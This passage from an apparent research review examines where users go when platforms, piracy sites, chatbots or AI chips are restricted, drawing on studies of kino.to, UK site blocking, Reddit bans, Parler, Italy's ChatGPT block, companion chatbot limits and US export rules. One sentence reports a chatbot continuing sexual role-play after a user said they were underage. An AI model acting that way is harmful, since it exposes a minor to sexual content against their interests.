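*Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) measured the effect of closing kino.to using 2011 browsing records from the audience measurement company Nielsen, which covered 5,000 people each in Germany, France, Italy and the UK for the whole year. Almost nobody outside Germany used kino.to, so the other three countries served as the comparison group for a difference-in-differences estimate.

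Before the raid, kino.to received 79% of German visits to unlicensed streaming sites. Afterwards, its former users' visits to all such sites fell by only about 27%. If kino.to had received 79% of these users' own visits, then 52 of every 79 visits to it moved to other unlicensed sites, a diversion ratio of about two thirds. This rough figure is probably low, because the 79% also counts visits by people who never used kino.to.

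Switching was easiest for the 43% of kino.to's users who had already visited other unlicensed sites, and they increased their visits to those sites more than people who had used only kino.to. Visits to unlicensed sites fell most steeply in the first five weeks, after which former users returned to some of their old habits. Across all Germans in the sample, including those who had never used kino.to, these visits fell by 4.5%.

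News coverage of the raid drew in some new users. About 100 people in the sample had never visited kino.to but read an article about its closure, and their visits to unlicensed sites rose by about 35%. The increase was mainly among people who read articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. People who chose to read these articles may already have been curious about free films, so the coverage may not explain the whole rise.

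The closure did not increase visits to cinema websites, licensed video services or Amazon's DVD pages overall. In 2011 Europeans could not yet subscribe to a flat-rate service like Netflix, so people who lost a free catalogue had no comparable paid service to switch to. Over the next six months the unlicensed market split roughly evenly among an old rival, a new site called kinoX.to and a group of 17 smaller sites. Police would then have had to close several sites instead of one to repeat the raid's effect.

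### One site, then 19, then 53

UK courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites in several rounds, so researchers could compare a small block with larger ones in the same country. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied the blocking of The Pirate Bay in May 2012, 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The blocks applied to six providers that together had 98% of the market, but did not remove any films from the internet.

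Each block covered the whole country, so the researchers compared heavier and lighter users of the blocked sites, much as the OxyContin study compared states with higher and lower earlier misuse. They had individual browsing records for 24,620 people in 2014, but only averages for ten groups of users in each earlier round.

Visits to the blocked sites fell by roughly 80% or more every time. The other effects differed:

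| Sites blocked | Visits to other unlicensed sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2012) | Rose at torrent sites | Rose | No lasting change |
| 19 (2013) | Fell at cyberlockers, but not at torrent sites | Rose | Up 8% |
| 53 (2014) | Fell | No clear change | Up 7% to 12% |

Torrent sites help people download files from one another's computers. The percentage increases for paid streaming apply only to people who had used the blocked sites. In 2014 they amounted to just 0.16 to 0.25 extra visits per person a month.

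Danaher and colleagues think the number of blocked sites matters because finding a new piracy site takes effort. People who lose one site usually know another, but those who lose every site they know have to search for a new one, which may be hard to use or full of malicious software. A paid service then looks more attractive.

Suppose there are 20 popular sites and each user knows three of them, chosen at random. If one or two sites are blocked, every user still knows at least one that is available. Blocking 10 leaves 11% of users without a familiar site, blocking 15 leaves 40%, and blocking 19 leaves 85%. The first few blocks therefore have little effect, and each later one has more. Real users mostly know the biggest sites, so blocking those together would have an effect sooner.

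In 2013, visits fell at cyberlockers but not at torrent sites. Like kino.to, some of the blocked sites were catalogues of links to cyberlockers, so blocking them made files on cyberlockers harder to find and had no effect on torrents. This supports the explanation that blocks work by making pirated files harder to find. If a large round of blocks instead frightened people by making enforcement look serious, visits should have fallen at every kind of piracy site.

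The 2012 block did reduce some use. In the heaviest-use group, average monthly visits to The Pirate Bay fell from 231 to 12. Visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103, so only about a tenth of the lost visits reappeared on those sites. Visits are an imperfect measure, because one visit can lead to several downloads and the researchers may have missed some copies of the blocked site. Even so, the block's main failure seems to have been that it didn't turn these people into paying customers.

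### Bans on communities within Reddit

People who lose a film site can watch the same films elsewhere, but members of a closed forum also lose their community. Studies of communities that were shut down therefore need to measure how many people moved and how they behaved afterwards.

In 2015 the discussion site Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking overweight people that had more than 150,000 subscribers, and a smaller forum devoted to racist abuse. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, identified hate words typical of the two forums and tracked them in members' posts across Reddit, using similar users as a comparison group. More members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed used at least 80% fewer of the hate words, and hate speech did not change significantly in the forums they moved into.

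Part of that 80% may reflect the loss of the forums themselves, where members had used these words most. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, raise this problem and avoid it by counting only comments made outside the banned forums. They studied June 2020, when Reddit banned about 2,000 forums at once but left their users' accounts open. Members of those forums used about 20% fewer slurs elsewhere on Reddit than they otherwise would have. Their slur use also fell relative to that of other people in the same discussions, so the fall was not just a result of moving to politer forums.

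After the ban, the most active members of the banned forums wrote 10% more comments on the rest of Reddit, and there was no sign that anyone had rebuilt the forums there. The rest of Reddit, which was more closely moderated, thus became the main substitute for them.

Studies of the same ban disagree about how many people left. *The Great Ban* (2024) reports that 15.6% of the banned forums' core users left Reddit. Some of them might have left anyway, since people often drift away from websites. According to *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024), the average toxicity of those who remained fell by 4.1%, but about 5% of all users became much more toxic.

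Researchers cannot tell from Reddit data what people did after they left. Some moved to Voat, a similar site, after four of Reddit's largest bans between 2015 and 2020. Voat was a poor replacement for most purposes. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) compared six general-interest forums, on subjects such as gaming and funny pictures, and found 158 times as much activity on Reddit as on Voat. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, which studied two of the bans, found that people who moved generally posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit.

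### Communities that set up their own sites

More activity is likely to move to a substitute when a community's leaders set one up. Moderators of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, built thedonald.win before February 2020, when Reddit stopped most members from posting. A former core member of r/Incels, a forum for "involuntary celibate" men, created incels.co when Reddit banned that forum in November 2017. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, compared activity in the 120 days before and after each move.

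| | The_Donald, on Reddit | The_Donald, on its own site | Incels, on Reddit | Incels, on its own site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that posted | 80,002 | 38,510 | 18,088 | 2,270 |
| Posts and comments | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 358,000 | 411,000 |

One new site had about half as many posting accounts as the forum it replaced, and the other had about an eighth as many. These figures include newcomers, so the share of old members who moved was probably smaller.

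The number of posts held up much better than the number of people. Average posts per account almost doubled at thedonald.win and rose ninefold at incels.co. To find out whether moving had made people more active, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for identical usernames on the old and new sites, and found 8,651 for The_Donald and 286 for Incels. These users had posted far more than the average member on Reddit. After the move they typically posted less, by about 43% for The_Donald and 31% for Incels. The averages rose because most casual members did not move.

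The researchers nonetheless report that daily posts fell by 55% of their earlier average for The_Donald and 73% for Incels. Each drop is the gap, at the moment of the move, between a trend line fitted to the days before and one fitted to the days after. The drops differ from the change in the totals because r/Incels had been growing quickly, so its activity just before the ban was well above its average for the previous four months. Activity at thedonald.win also rose after its initial fall, especially after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Missing Reddit records may also make the earlier totals too low.

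Moving made one of the communities more hostile. At thedonald.win, software rated a larger share of posts about the community's usual targets, such as Democrats and leftists, as toxic. That share rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. At incels.co, the share did not change significantly.

Whether total harm rose depends on how activity is measured. If 45% of The_Donald's posting survived and each post was 42% more harmful, total harm fell to 64% of its former level (0.45 × 1.42). If 90% survived, as the totals suggest, harm rose to 128%. Both figures are crude. The rise in toxicity was fading, and members mentioned their usual targets less often after the move. But a study that measured only the days around the closure would make the ban look better than one that covered the following four months.

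The separate sites also attracted fewer newcomers a day, a drop of about 30% from the earlier average for The_Donald and a larger drop for Incels. If such a community does harm mainly by recruiting, a smaller and angrier site may still be an improvement.

A less moderated site may also give people fewer opponents to abuse. In *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) studied people who joined Gettr, a network popular with the far right. People banned from Twitter were five times as active on Gettr as those who still used both networks. But people who used both were more toxic on Twitter than on Gettr, because on Twitter they could argue with people who disagreed with them.

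### Parler's six weeks offline

Parler was a social network with about 2.3 million daily users, many of them on the far right. On 11 January 2021, five days after the riot at the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler returned with another hosting company on 25 February.

In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used Nielsen panels that recorded which sites and apps Americans opened, so their data included people who read without posting, whom studies of posts miss. They compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who had used other fringe networks, such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram, but had spent little or no time on Parler.

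On phones, Parler's closure cut the chance that a user would visit it on a given day by 17.6 percentage points and raised the chance that they would visit another fringe network by 15.9 points. On computers, the figures were 7.4 and 10.9 points. Users' total use of fringe networks, including Parler, did not change significantly on either device.

On phones, the gain on other networks was about 90% of the loss from the closure, and on computers it was more than 100%. Substitution therefore seems to have cancelled the closure's effect, although the estimates are imprecise. The study did not test whether people's behaviour became more extreme on the other networks.

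Switching was easy because the rivals already existed and had similar users, and because every Parler user lost access at the same moment, so friends could move together. Many users also wanted to discuss the riot and the change of president. These events also weaken the study's evidence, because Parler's users may have used other networks more simply because they reacted to the events more strongly than the comparison group did.

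Stricter rules can change users' behaviour while a platform stays open. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that existing users became less toxic after Parler tightened its guidelines, but shared more links to questionable sources. Some users had moved to other fringe networks, and the study could not track them there.

### When a government blocks a platform

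China blocked Instagram in late September 2014, during pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong. Many people got VPNs, which could restore access. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reported that four of the country's 50 most popular free apps on 30 September were VPNs. One of them, VPN Express, rose from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in one day, according to a summary of later research by Lantern, which makes software for bypassing censorship.

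The VPNs also gave users access to sites that China had blocked for years. Hobbs and Roberts found in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* that the Instagram block increased the number of people in China who used Twitter and Facebook. Some users who had shown no interest in politics began to discuss the protests. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages about Communist Party leaders and Tiananmen Square also received a burst of visits, according to an interview published by the Open Technology Fund.

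Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People who had not thought it worth installing a VPN to read about politics installed one for Instagram, and could then reach political sites with no extra effort. The substitutes were also less regulated, in that the government could not censor them. The shift lasted at least a month. According to Lantern's summary, Chinese-language Twitter accounts had 33,750 more followers on 1 November than expected from the earlier trend.

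The gateway effect occurs when a block interrupts an existing habit. Someone who has never used a service has little reason to install a VPN to reach it. A rule for a new AI product might therefore cause less circumvention than the same rule applied after millions of people rely on the product.

Three later cases involved substitutes that were easy to reach without a VPN. India banned TikTok in June 2020 and kept the ban in place. Instagram introduced its short-video feature, Reels, there within weeks, and YouTube began testing its own, Shorts, in September. Much of the audience thus had a lasting substitute on large platforms that already operated under Indian law.

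Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X at the end of August 2024, after the company defied its orders, and threatened heavy fines for people who used a VPN to reach the site. Within days Bluesky, a smaller network with a similar design, announced about two million new users. The court lifted the block in October. The sign-ups show that many people tried a substitute, but they don't show how many stayed once X was back. Bluesky had its own moderators and was subject to the same court's orders, so people who moved there did not escape regulation.

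In January 2025, many American TikTok users joined RedNote, a Chinese social network, before a US law against TikTok took effect. TikTok then went offline for less than a day, and RedNote soon fell from the top of the US download charts. The law named TikTok's owner and not RedNote's, so the US regulated RedNote less than TikTok, though RedNote's content rules were stricter because it follows Chinese censorship.

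### Coordination, duration and lawful alternatives

Parler's users moved to networks that were still open, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest acting against several fringe platforms at once. Blocking many sites together has raised legal viewing outside the UK too, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, which describes a 2024 working paper by Danaher and others. Visits to legal video sites rose by 8.1% after India blocked 380 piracy sites in 2019, by 3.1% after it blocked another 173 in 2020, and by 5.2% after Brazil blocked 174 in 2021. Visits to unblocked piracy sites rose significantly in Brazil but not in India, so the Brazilian block moved some piracy to other sites.

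Closing one service can have the effect of a coordinated shutdown if many others depend on it. In 2012, US authorities shut down Megaupload, a cyberlocker with more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, and links to those files on many other sites stopped working at once. Digital revenue from Hollywood films then rose by 6.5% to 8.5%, according to an earlier study that Danaher and colleagues cite. The raid on kino.to, by contrast, had left the files in place, so a new catalogue could link to them again.

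It is less clear how long these effects last. The UK study followed people for only three months after each block, and Danaher told TorrentFreak that panels shrink quickly when researchers ask to follow the same people for longer. The effects of the kino.to closure faded, and TorrentFreak mentions an Italian study of more than two dozen blocked sites that also found short-lived effects. Another study, described in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*, found that some households gave up piracy while others learned to get around the blocks.

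A permanent block gives people more time to find a way round it, but also more reason to settle on a lawful service. A temporary block may have neither effect. Parler's users could return after six weeks, and by then many had tried its rivals.

The growth of lawful paid streaming may explain part of the apparent effect of blocking more sites in the UK. Netflix launched there in January 2012, only four months before the block of The Pirate Bay, and paid streaming was better established by the time of the larger blocks. Because the number of blocked sites and the appeal of paid streaming increased together, the UK data cannot fully separate their effects.

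In November 2015, when Netflix was already popular in Brazil, police there closed one piracy streaming site, MegafilmesHD. Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025), in *From Bootleg to Binge*, followed 2,557 Brazilians for three months before and after the closure. Users of the closed site made 20% more visits to other piracy streaming sites than they otherwise would have, and spent 61% more time there. But they also made 6% more visits to Netflix, so closing a single site was enough to increase legal viewing.

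The Motion Picture Association, which campaigns for site blocking, gives unrestricted money to the Carnegie Mellon University initiative behind the UK and Brazilian studies. The researchers say they work independently of the association. Some of their results are unfavourable to blocking, such as the failure of the 2012 block and the rise in piracy elsewhere in Brazil.

After MegafilmesHD closed, students and unemployed people increased their use of Netflix, a lawful alternative, less than others did, probably because they could not afford it. The researchers suggest offering cheaper or advertising-funded versions to reach these groups.

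## Limits on AI chatbots and where their users go

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT, objecting that its developer, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI had responded to its concerns. ChatGPT was then only five months old and far less capable than today's chatbots, but the block is still useful evidence because researchers could compare Italians with people in nearby countries who kept their access.

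### How Italians got round the ChatGPT block

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, could not get daily figures on VPN use, so they looked at Google searches for VPNs and at use of Tor, a free network that hides where a connection comes from. They used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block.

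On the first working day, VPN searches were 52 points above the prediction, on a scale where a country's busiest day scores 100. The excess faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. That week, about 9% more Italians than predicted entered Tor through bridges, which are unlisted entry points. The number using ordinary entry points hardly changed.

The rise in bridge use is weak evidence that people were reaching ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that people chose bridges so that ChatGPT would not recognise and refuse them, but a bridge hides Tor use only from the internet provider. Traffic reaches the website from the same kind of exit point with or without a bridge. The jump in searches is clearer evidence that people wanted to get round the block, but it doesn't show how many succeeded.

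### What the block did to programmers' work

Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly studied whether losing ChatGPT changed how much programmers produced. They followed more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. Overall, Italians' output did not change significantly, except that they closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks.

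Less experienced programmers (who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) did more work without ChatGPT. Their chance of recording any output was about 10% higher on the first two working days, but the gain then shrank. One explanation the researchers offer is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023, and novices took longer to spot the errors.

An earlier version of the 2024 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that software releases by Italian programmers who listed an organisation on their profile fell by about 50% for two working days. However, only about 2% of these programmers made a release on a given day, and broader measures of their activity showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaces that result with a quite different one.

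Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied Italy's block of ChatGPT using four months of data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. During the four weeks of the block, Italian users' output fell by 6.4% and they took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages. Output fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned.

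The two studies disagree about novices. They define the group differently and use different comparison countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky record only whether a person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues count how much they did. The longer study better shows how losing a tool affects ordinary work. Novices' activity could also have risen for the first few days and still fallen over the month.

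Bonabi and colleagues tested whether programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot, an AI code-completion tool that the block did not affect. If many had, output should have fallen less in the programming languages that Copilot fully supported. It fell by 5.2% in those languages and 8.5% in the others. Switching would produce a difference in this direction, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance, and the researchers found no evidence of substantial switching. Copilot also cost money, while ChatGPT was free.

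They also checked whether VPNs had distorted the results by analysing the first week alone, assuming that few people would have started using one so soon. However, searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, which suggests that many people did and makes the check less reassuring. Even so, any VPN use would mean that the true effect of losing ChatGPT was larger than 6.4%.

A fall in output that lasts for weeks suggests that some people stopped using ChatGPT and didn't find an equally good substitute. If nearly everyone had reached ChatGPT through a VPN within days, or found an equally good tool, their output should have recovered. However, neither study measured ChatGPT use, so neither shows what share of it stopped.

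The result may depend heavily on when the block happened. Google did not open Bard to EU users until July 2023, and Anthropic did not launch Claude in Europe until May 2024, although Kreitmeir and Raschky write that both rival chatbots were still accessible during the block. The nearest free substitute was probably the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which ran on an OpenAI model.

Users now have far more choice. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey of people who use AI assistants, found that only 17.6% relied on a single one and many used two or three. If a government blocked one assistant today, most of these people could switch to another they already used. Output would probably fall less than it did in Italy, and the diversion ratio would probably be much higher.

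### Replika and the loss of a particular companion

People can switch assistants fairly easily, but they may not accept a different companion. Each user of Replika, a companion chatbot app, builds a relationship with a single character. The Garante took action against Replika in February 2023, two months before it blocked ChatGPT, and the app's owner then removed erotic role-play.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compared Reddit posts from before and after the removal. Users wrote more about sadness and loss, as people do after a death, and about mental health problems and refunds. They also expressed anger and disgust at the company. The study had no comparison group, and people who post on a Replika forum are probably more attached than the average user, so it cannot show how common these reactions were.

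De Freitas and colleagues later studied the Replika change and OpenAI's launch of GPT-5, which also changed a chatbot that some users were attached to. According to a summary in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), they analysed 54,861 posts and surveyed 1,452 people. After each change, users wrote more negatively, more often described the change as a loss, and expressed a stronger wish for the old version.

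Users' wish for the old version suggests that other apps were poor substitutes. When substitutes are poor, a smaller share of use moves elsewhere, but a restriction can harm people who keep using the app or stop. The same summary cites a preprint by Do and colleagues, in which expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after such disruptions. In March 2023, Replika's owner restored the feature for people who had joined before February, which removed much of their reason to leave.

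*Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, found that people complained when platforms such as Replika and Character.AI tightened their limits on sexual, violent or emotionally intense role-play. Others often replied by recommending other platforms, mostly ones with looser moderation. Several people stopped using a particular platform but kept using intimate chatbots.

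The recommendations show which way users would move, towards services with fewer limits, but not how many did. People who lost interest in companion chatbots had little reason to stay in these discussions and say so. A study of the posts will therefore tend to miss people who stopped using these chatbots, just as a restricted service's records tend to miss people who switched to a substitute.

### Character.AI and its under-18s

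Character.AI let people talk to millions of characters that other users had made, and it was especially popular with teenagers. In late 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide sued the company, and other families later sued too. From 25 November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters and offered them interactive stories instead.

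The evidence on what these teenagers did next is mostly anecdotal. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the service, describes its age limits as weakly enforced and easy to avoid by signing up with a false age. As evidence that young people still got in, it cites the characters and funny conversations they share on TikTok. Such videos can show that some teenagers have access, but not what share of those who had it before still do.

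*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examines teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots and reports that some users supported limits on sexual content for minors but objected to losing emotional and creative uses too. Those who had used a chatbot to cope with difficulties felt its sudden removal as a loss of support, and they asked for time to adjust and for alternatives.

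The study also shows why telling a chatbot one's age may offer little protection. One user said during role-play that they were underage, and the chatbot continued with sexual language and unwanted touching of the user's character. A teenager who used a false birth date to get onto the adult version of a service would have to rely on the chatbot to react to such remarks.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, attributes it to legal fees and to the cost of running the chatbots, which far exceeded the company's income. The company had struggled to make a profit long before the limit, so its bankruptcy is weak evidence that the limit drove users away.

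The bankruptcy revealed that the company held data on about 21 million people, at least 2.1 million of them minors. These figures count accounts, some of which may have been unused for a year or more. Teenagers who had signed up with an adult's birth date would be counted among the other 19 million. The figures therefore cannot show how many under-18s left after November 2025, or how many stayed by claiming to be older.

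Forty-two state attorneys general opposed the sale of this data (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million and would keep it running, but that under-18s' accounts and data would not go to the buyer. Any teenagers still using the permitted features would then lose their accounts too, and have to give a false age, go elsewhere or stop.

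### China's rules on humanlike AI

The largest restriction on companion chatbots so far took effect in China on 15 July 2026. The rules, which five state agencies issued in April, prohibit services from inducing emotional dependence and require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. They ban virtual partners and family members for minors but not for adults. According to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), they were the country's first regulations on AI companions.

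Several large companies nonetheless withdrew AI companions from all users, much as Pornhub blocked adults in American states that only required it to check ages. ByteDance's Doubao, an AI assistant with 382 million monthly users in June, and Alibaba's Qwen removed the feature that let people create their own characters. Qwen removed it immediately, while Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to Maoxiang, a ByteDance companion app, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

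Some smaller companies tried to attract Doubao's users. The Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in July, in *千万人与豆包AI伴侣共度的最后一周，哪些小厂在“商战”中喝汤？* (2026), that apps such as Xingye offered tools to move a companion with one click and promised users they would never lose contact. One person who had left Doubao for Xingye no longer trusted the big companies. The report suggests that Doubao's owner wanted to keep the legal risk of intimate conversations away from its main product, and that long conversations were expensive to provide for free.

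*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful account of what users did. It analyses 89 posts, with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, on the Chinese social network RedNote from April to August 2026. Some people kept their old accounts, hoping their companions would return. Others copied conversation histories and character descriptions to another platform, or tried to rebuild a companion with a model they ran themselves. Some uninstalled the apps, cancelled subscriptions, or said goodbye to their companions and tried to manage without them.

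Moving the records did not always restore the companion. One user found that details from earlier conversations were still available after the move and that they could talk naturally. Another said their companion now referred to events that had never happened between them, and a third felt they had lost their lover a second time. How well the companion carried over depended partly on the new platform's model, its memory and whether it could send messages unprompted.

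Users also discussed running AI models on their own computers, but this took equipment and skill. When someone recommended rebuilding a companion locally, another user replied that they had no computer. Others connected their own software to a company's model over the internet, but the company could still cut them off. The study therefore shows that open-weight models were a substitute for only some users.

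Yuan and colleagues did not estimate how common each response was, and their sample could not support such an estimate. People who post about losing a companion were probably among the most attached users. By the time the researchers collected the discussions, 31 of the 120 posts they had selected were no longer accessible. The share missing was highest among posts from after the shutdown (14 of 34), which are the most useful for learning where people went.

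The press accounts have the same limits. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Associated Press interviews with users who uninstalled apps in protest or tried to rebuild their relationships elsewhere. One woman Sixth Tone interviewed had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a character based on her former boyfriend. She moved it to Maoxiang and paid to create another on a different platform, but neither felt the same. She would appear in user counts as a gain for two services, although she would have gone back to Doubao and paid for it.

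These reports show that some people moved to other apps and what the move was like for them, but they do not give a diversion ratio. Calculating one would require data on time spent on Doubao's companions before July and on Maoxiang, Xingye and other apps afterwards. Download rankings would not be enough, because someone who installs three apps to replace a lost companion may soon stop using all of them.

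The nearest substitute may have been Doubao itself. TMTPost reports that the rules do not apply to services for customer support, general questions, work, education or research. Doubao's standard assistant remained available after the shutdown, and according to the same report, very many people already confided in it. Someone who lost a custom character could keep talking about the same problems in the same app. If that happened often, ByteDance's records would show a fall in companion use while much of the emotional use that worried regulators continued.

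### What the new rules leave outside

Other governments are introducing limits on chatbots and AI image tools. Some limits apply to a kind of service, others to a kind of content or a group of users, and this affects where displaced users can go.

| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves outside |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, industry codes from March 2026 | Under-18s' access to sexual and other harmful material, including from AI companions | Companions that avoid such material |
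| United Kingdom, planned | Under-18s' use of romantic or sexual chatbots | Chatbots for friendship or advice, unless the final definition is wider |
| California, law in force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots must say that they are AI, respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and limit sexual content for known minors | Minors whom the company does not know to be minors; customer service bots and most game characters |
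| European Union, ban from 2 December 2026 | AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent | In practice, models that people run privately |

None of these rules restricts companionship itself for adults, and the Australian and Californian rules also let minors have a non-sexual companion. A teenager can therefore continue a friendship with a chatbot on the same service, and has less reason to look for an unregulated one. A ban on all companion chatbots for minors would push more of them to lie about their age, switch to another service or give up companion chatbots. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, proposed such a ban, along with age checks for chatbot users.

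The British plan most directly raises the question of which chatbots a rule should cover. A general assistant can act as a romantic partner if a user asks, even though its maker does not advertise it as one. If the rule covers only services designed for romance, it will leave out the assistants that many teenagers already use for homework. If it covers any chatbot capable of romantic conversation, general assistants will have to check ages or refuse such requests. California's law avoids part of this problem because its definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a person's social needs, not only on how the company markets it.

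The EU ban applies to a different kind of use, in which the person harmed is usually the one in the picture and has no say in whether the user moves to another tool. A user who loses a website that makes nude images can look for a foreign site that ignores the law, or download an open-weight image model and run it at home. The ban is part of the EU's AI Act, which places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, although other laws may make it a crime to create or share the images.

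Even so, the ban could greatly reduce the number of images, because many people who would upload a classmate's photo to an app that does everything in seconds would not install and configure an image model. The few who did might produce more images than the average app user, so any measure of the ban's effect should count images as well as people. By 5 December 2026 the ban had been in force for only three days, which is far too short to measure either.

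### School bans on generative AI

In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. A district can block AI services on its own network, devices and accounts. It has much less control over a phone with a mobile connection or a laptop at home.

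In January 2023, New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices, and it dropped the block that May. Students could still use ChatGPT on other networks and devices, so there was no way to tell from the block whether they had stopped using AI for schoolwork or were just waiting until the evening.

It is too early for good data on how much use the 2026 bans have moved to personal accounts. The districts' network records will show a fall whether pupils have stopped using chatbots or moved to personal accounts. Surveys could help, but pupils may not admit to breaking a school rule, even anonymously. Researchers could also compare homework with work done under supervision. If AI use has only moved home, the gap between the two should remain.

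Home use may also have fewer safeguards. A school can choose an AI service that protects pupils' data by contract and lets teachers see pupils' questions. A pupil's personal account has neither safeguard, and the pupil may have given a false age to open it. This would matter most in high schools, where more students have their own phones and accounts. A ban is more likely to reduce use among younger children who depend on school devices, as many in New York's elementary schools probably do.

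### Why limiting the largest services may still protect most users

The strongest argument for these limits is that most people use what is popular, free and already on their phone. Doubao's companions required almost no set-up. TMTPost notes that users of SillyTavern, a program for creating AI characters, have to build and adjust them from scratch, and that people in China need special network tools to reach ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Many people who talked to a character only now and then would probably not go to that trouble to replace it.

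The Reddit and adult-site cases support this, though they concern other technologies. Most accounts that had posted in the two Reddit communities did not follow them to their new sites. Restricted adult sites lost some of the time users spent on them, and half of that time did not reappear on any site the researchers measured.

A limit on a few large companies is also easier to enforce. Regulators can inspect the companies' safeguards and fine them, and one change to a service with hundreds of millions of users reaches more people than action against dozens of small apps. A small app that attracts many displaced users may become large enough for a regulator to notice.

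The argument is weaker for the most attached users, who may also be the most vulnerable. They have the strongest reason to try another app, a paid service or a model on their own computer. The studies of Replika and China's shutdown suggest that such users exist, but don't show how many there are or how often they switch to something more harmful.

For this group, how a service closes may matter as much as whether it closes. Users in China asked for longer notice, complete copies of their conversations and help with moving. These measures would soften the loss but also make it easier to switch to a substitute. The effect on harm depends on where users go. Doubao directed its users to Maoxiang, which the same company runs under the same rules, whereas a user who exports two years of conversations to a private model moves them where no regulator can see them.

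## Limits on AI models and chips, and the move to open or foreign models

Companies and laboratories also look for substitutes when they lose access to a technology. Chinese AI laboratories cannot freely buy the best American chips or use the leading American models, so they rent computing power abroad, use Chinese chips and find ways to use less computing power. American businesses do not face these limits, yet many are adopting Chinese open-weight models, so substitutes can spread even without restrictions.

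### Renting chips that China could not import

Developers train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has limited exports of these chips to China and tightened the limits several times. But BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, a January 2026 briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A Chinese laboratory could therefore get around the limits, generally lawfully, by renting Nvidia chips in a third country.

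ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, put the rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Analysts use the H100, which dates from 2022, as a unit for comparing different chips.

That forecast came a few weeks before BIS changed the rules. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing limits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that under the new rule, in force since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in a few other places such as Macau. The threshold is 12 million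 units of total processing performance, the score BIS uses to rate chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, a tiny fraction of what Chinese companies were renting.

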